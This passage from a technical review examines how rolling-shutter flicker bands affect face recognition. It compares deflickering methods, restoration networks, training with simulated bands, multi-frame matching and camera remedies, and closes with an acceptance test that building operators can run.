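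### Correcting rows with a longer exposure

Yoo, Im and Paik (2014), in *Flicker Removal for CMOS Wide Dynamic Range Imaging*, corrected flicker in a short-exposure image by using its correlation with a second image taken at a different exposure. High-dynamic-range cameras already take such pairs.

In a simple version of this method, the long exposure lasts a whole number of flicker cycles, so it has no bands. The software scales it to the same overall brightness as the short exposure and compares the two row by row. If a row in the short picture is 70% as bright as the same row in the long one, the software divides the short picture's row by 0.7. The long picture can be somewhat blurred, because sideways blur hardly changes a row's average brightness and the short picture supplies the sharp detail.

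This correction only brightens or darkens whole rows, so it can't add false features such as an eyebrow or a beard. However, it also brightens the noise in dark rows, and it can't recover rows that received no light. It assumes that the flicker is equally strong across each row. If a window lights one cheek, that cheek might fall to 90% of its normal brightness in a dark band while the other falls to 70%. Correcting both by the average of 80% leaves the window-lit cheek about 12% too bright and the other about 12% too dark.

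### Networks that remove bands

The first learned method for single pictures was *DeflickerCycleGAN* (2023). It trains on flickering and clean pictures of different scenes, so nobody has to photograph the same scene twice. One network learns to remove flicker and another to add it. Training penalises any change to a picture that passes through both, as well as blurred edges and distorted colours. The networks that evaluate the results during training can also detect flicker, which could avoid unnecessary processing of clean pictures.

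Qu and colleagues tested this and other networks on the real pictures in *BurstDeflicker*. They kept about a fifth of the data for testing and compared each restored picture with the long-exposure version. Their main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

score = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical error)

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures, in grey levels out of 255. Halving it adds about 6 dB. The table also includes Flickerformer, a network Qu and colleagues introduced in *It Takes Two*. The last column is approximate because it is converted from the average scores.

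| Network | Frames used | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeflickerCycleGAN, as released | 1 | 20.4 dB | 24 levels |
| DeflickerCycleGAN, retrained on *BurstDeflicker* | 1 | 26.4 dB | 12 levels |
| Restormer, a general restoration network | 1 | 27.3 dB | 11 levels |
| Restormer | 2 | 30.3 dB | 8 levels |
| Restormer | 3 | 30.6 dB | 7.5 levels |
| Flickerformer | 3 | 31.2 dB | 7 levels |

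Adding a second frame helps far more than adding a third, because two frames often already show most of the scene in good light. Training data matters even more. Restormer scored 24.5 dB after training on simulated bands alone and 30.5 dB after training on the real pictures and composites made from them.

To teach the networks about movement, Qu and colleagues made composites by placing green-screen footage of moving subjects over real flickering backgrounds, because they couldn't photograph a moving scene twice. This reduced ghosting, the faint double images that appear when a network treats movement as flicker. But they put the same footage over the flickering and the clean backgrounds, so the moving subjects have no lamp bands to remove. A network trained this way may learn to leave moving people unchanged, which could leave bands on someone walking past a camera under a flickering tube.

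Flickerformer has three components designed around the regularity of the bands:

- The first compares the phases of the waves in the three frames, and so where their peaks fall, to decide what to take from each frame.
- The second compares the picture's features with shifted copies of themselves to find patterns that repeat.
- The third separates horizontal from vertical changes in brightness and uses them to locate the dark bands.

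Each component improved the score by 0.28 to 0.38 dB when added alone to a comparison network. But the first component's formula, as printed, takes the absolute value of the product of two complex numbers of length 1. The result is always 1, so it can't distinguish a useful frame from a useless one. The released code may calculate something else.

Flickerformer beat the next-best network by 0.58 dB, a reduction in error of about 6%, with a fifth as many parameters. It still needs about 129 billion arithmetic operations to restore each picture. It also performs poorly when no frame shows a region in good light, as can happen when a lamp goes completely dark. It does not generalize to other sources of flicker. On filmed screens, *VDFP* reports that the released version scored slightly worse than no treatment, at 0.6445 against 0.6471 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect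 match.

### Why a good score may not help recognition

None of these scores measures whether a face still matches the right person. If a restored picture were perfect except for the eyes, which covered 2% of it and were wrong by 40 grey levels, it would score about 33 dB. That is better than Flickerformer's average, even though the eyes are one of the worst places for an error in face recognition.

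On a mid-grey wall at 1/1000 of a second, untreated bands from the earlier lamp with a modulation depth of 0.3 give a typical error of about 13 levels, or 26 dB. Bands from an LED at the European flicker limit give about 4 levels, or 36 dB, which is a smaller error than the best network leaves on the *BurstDeflicker* pictures. Many of those pictures have much harsher flicker, so the network probably makes smaller errors on mild bands, but repairing faint bands may still add more error than it removes.

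### The one test on face recognition

Li and colleagues tried removing the simulated stripes of their attack with an existing destriping method designed for satellite images. They then repeated the tests on the retrained PubFig classifier and on pairs of faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The "before" figures for the pairs are for SphereFace.

| Test | Stripes | Attack success, before and after | Victim accepted, before and after |
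|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, retrained classifier | Single-colour | 77% → 26% | 92% → 89% |
| PubFig, retrained classifier | Coloured | 89% → 80% | 98% → 90% |
| Face pairs, fixed network | Single-colour | 34% → 18% | 92% → 84% |
| Face pairs, fixed network | Coloured | 82% → 53% | 92% → 89% |

Destriping worked best against single-colour stripes on the retrained classifier, but a quarter of those attacks still succeeded. It also raised the share of victims' pictures that were rejected. With coloured stripes on PubFig, that share rose from 2.5% to 10%, and with single-colour stripes on the face pairs, it roughly doubled.

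Li and colleagues suggest that the filter left some of the stripes and removed some of the face's texture. Coloured stripes may be harder to remove because they have different widths in red, green and blue.

It is hard to predict from this what would happen with real lamps, because mains bands are broader than the simulated stripes and a filter that looks for narrow stripes might leave them untouched. A method designed for lamp flicker might do better, but neither *BurstDeflicker* nor *It Takes Two* includes a recognition test.

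### When repair changes the face

Face restoration networks fill in missing detail with what they have learned about faces in general, so the result can look convincing and still be wrong. *Show and Polish* (2025) reports that some of the methods it tested added facial hair or turned single eyelids into double ones. *IQPFR* (2025) states that no method, including its own, can preserve identity perfectly, because many faces could have produced the same degraded image.

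How restoration affects recognition depends on the damage to the image. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), enhancement raised accuracy on badly degraded faces from 29.1% to 84.5%. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that applying restoration tools to every picture systematically reduced accuracy, "sometimes catastrophically". It recommends testing each tool with the recognition system it will be used with, because the two networks in the study responded differently.

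*OODFace* (2024) covers changes closer to flicker. Its average results after restoration are slightly negative for altered brightness (−0.40) and altered contrast (−1.58).

These findings are consistent if restoration helps when a picture has lost most of its detail and does harm when it hasn't. Soft bands from an office tube leave nearly all the detail in place, so redrawing the face with a network can improve little. Redrawing is more likely to help with the nearly black stripes from a dimmed panel, but there the network also has to invent the most detail. A system that repairs pictures should also keep the originals, because an auditor investigating possible tampering would need to see the stripes.

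### Training the recogniser to ignore bands

Instead of repairing pictures, developers could train the recognition network on faces with simulated bands. For a face crop H rows high, a simple recipe is

training picture = clean picture × [1 + a cos(2πny/H + φ)]

where y is the row, a is the depth of the bands, n is the number of bands across the face and φ is their position. The developers would choose all three at random for each picture, with n mostly between 1 and 2 for mains lamps and higher for dimmed panels. They should apply the formula before gamma correction and use both horizontal and vertical bands.

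The choice of training pairs matters as much as the formula. The network has to separate people by their faces when a pair shows two people with identical bands, and it has to keep the embeddings close when a pair shows the same person with and without bands.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this would work. In the small video forensics experiment described earlier, a network stopped misclassifying frame-rate peaks as mains flicker once its training included them as a separate class. The 6 dB gap between simulated and real training data in *BurstDeflicker* suggests that simulated bands alone may not be enough. Developers would also need to check that accuracy on other images doesn't fall, as it did on foggy images when Yin and colleagues made a classifier more robust to noise.

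After retraining the network, the operator also has to recompute every enrolled person's embedding from a stored picture or enrol everyone again, because the retrained network gives different embeddings. Customers of a commercial service usually can't retrain the network.

### Using several frames without repairing them

A system can also compare several frames with the enrolment picture and combine the decisions. In the earlier example, two people match only when their bands nearly line up. Under 100 Hz flicker, the band positions in the three frames are a third of a cycle apart, so at most one can fall within the quarter-cycle window that allows a match. Accepting the best of the three frames therefore gives a 75% chance of a false match, and requiring two of the three to match reduces that chance to zero.

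With 120 Hz flicker, the bands fall in the same place in all three frames, so the chance is 25% under either rule. Waiting an extra 3 milliseconds between frames would fix this by moving the bands about a third of their spacing from one frame to the next.

*Restore What Matters* (2026) studies restoration and recognition together on real degraded footage. Sampling frames, cropping to the relevant regions and skipping some videos improved both accuracy and speed. The footage was not chosen for flicker, but the same approach could favour frames in which no dark band crosses the eyes.

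### Taking a better picture

Taking a second picture at a band-free exposure has the most direct evidence of any remedy, because Qu and colleagues used such pictures as their clean references. The main drawback is blur, which is small when people stand still. Someone swaying at 0.1 metres a second moves 1 millimetre in 1/100 of a second, which is less than one pixel on a face 100 pixels wide. If the scene is too bright for that exposure, a grey filter that passes a quarter of the light lets a camera use 1/100 of a second instead of 1/400.

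Enrolment is the best place to start because people already stand still for it and it happens only once. A clean enrolment picture also prevents the false matches caused by shared bands, since bands in the later picture have nothing to match. In the simple embedding model from earlier, the similarity between two strangers falls from b² when both pictures have identical stripes to zero when only one has them.

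A global-shutter camera prevents the bands at any exposure, and the one in Köhler and colleagues' laser test recorded no stripes. But it costs more, and whole frames can still vary in brightness. Under the lamp with 0.3 modulation, a very short exposure could be up to 30% darker or brighter than average, although software can correct a uniform change far more easily than a band. A global-shutter camera may suit a turnstile where people don't stop, but replacing the lamp could be cheaper if only one entrance has the problem.

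### An acceptance test for operators

An operator can test whether flicker bands matter in a particular building by photographing the same people with the same camera, under the same lamp, at two exposures, such as 1/100 and 1/1000 of a second on a 50 Hz supply. Before photographing anyone, the operator should block the daylight, set any dimmer to its usual level and photograph a plain wall to confirm that only the short exposure has bands.

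The short exposure collects a tenth of the light, so its pictures are also noisier. To separate the effect of noise from that of the bands, the operator can repeat both exposures under a steady lamp of the same brightness. Any extra errors at the short exposure then come from noise.

With, say, 100 volunteers, the operator enrols each person at both exposures and later photographs them several times at each. This gives four comparisons:

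| Enrolment picture | Later picture | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Band-free | Band-free | Normal performance |
| Band-free | Short | Bands at the door |
| Short | Band-free | Bands at the enrolment desk |
| Short | Short | Bands in both places |

Because one picture per person could miss the worst case, the later pictures should be taken at irregular intervals so that the bands fall in different positions. *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, from a maker of camera-testing software, notes that flicker is difficult to sample because it depends on so many properties of the lamp and camera.

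To assess false rejections, the operator counts the people whose result changes between exposures. If six people pass at the band-free exposure and fail at the short one, and nobody does the reverse, a result this one-sided would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The log should also show whether face detection, the quality check, the liveness check or matching caused each failure, because each would need a different fix.

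A normal threshold produces too few false matches to compare. A looser threshold, set so that 1% of the 4,950 different-person pairs match in the band-free comparison, gives about 50. If the same threshold gives 100 when both pictures have bands, and there is no similar rise under the steady lamp, shared bands are probably making strangers look more alike. The operator should also check whether one or two people account for most of the increase.

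The operator can then switch on a remedy and repeat the test on pictures with and without bands. Suppose deflickering cuts rejections from 6% to 3% on pictures with bands but raises them from 1% to 2% on pictures without bands (invented figures). It would reduce total rejections only if more than a quarter of the system's pictures had bands.
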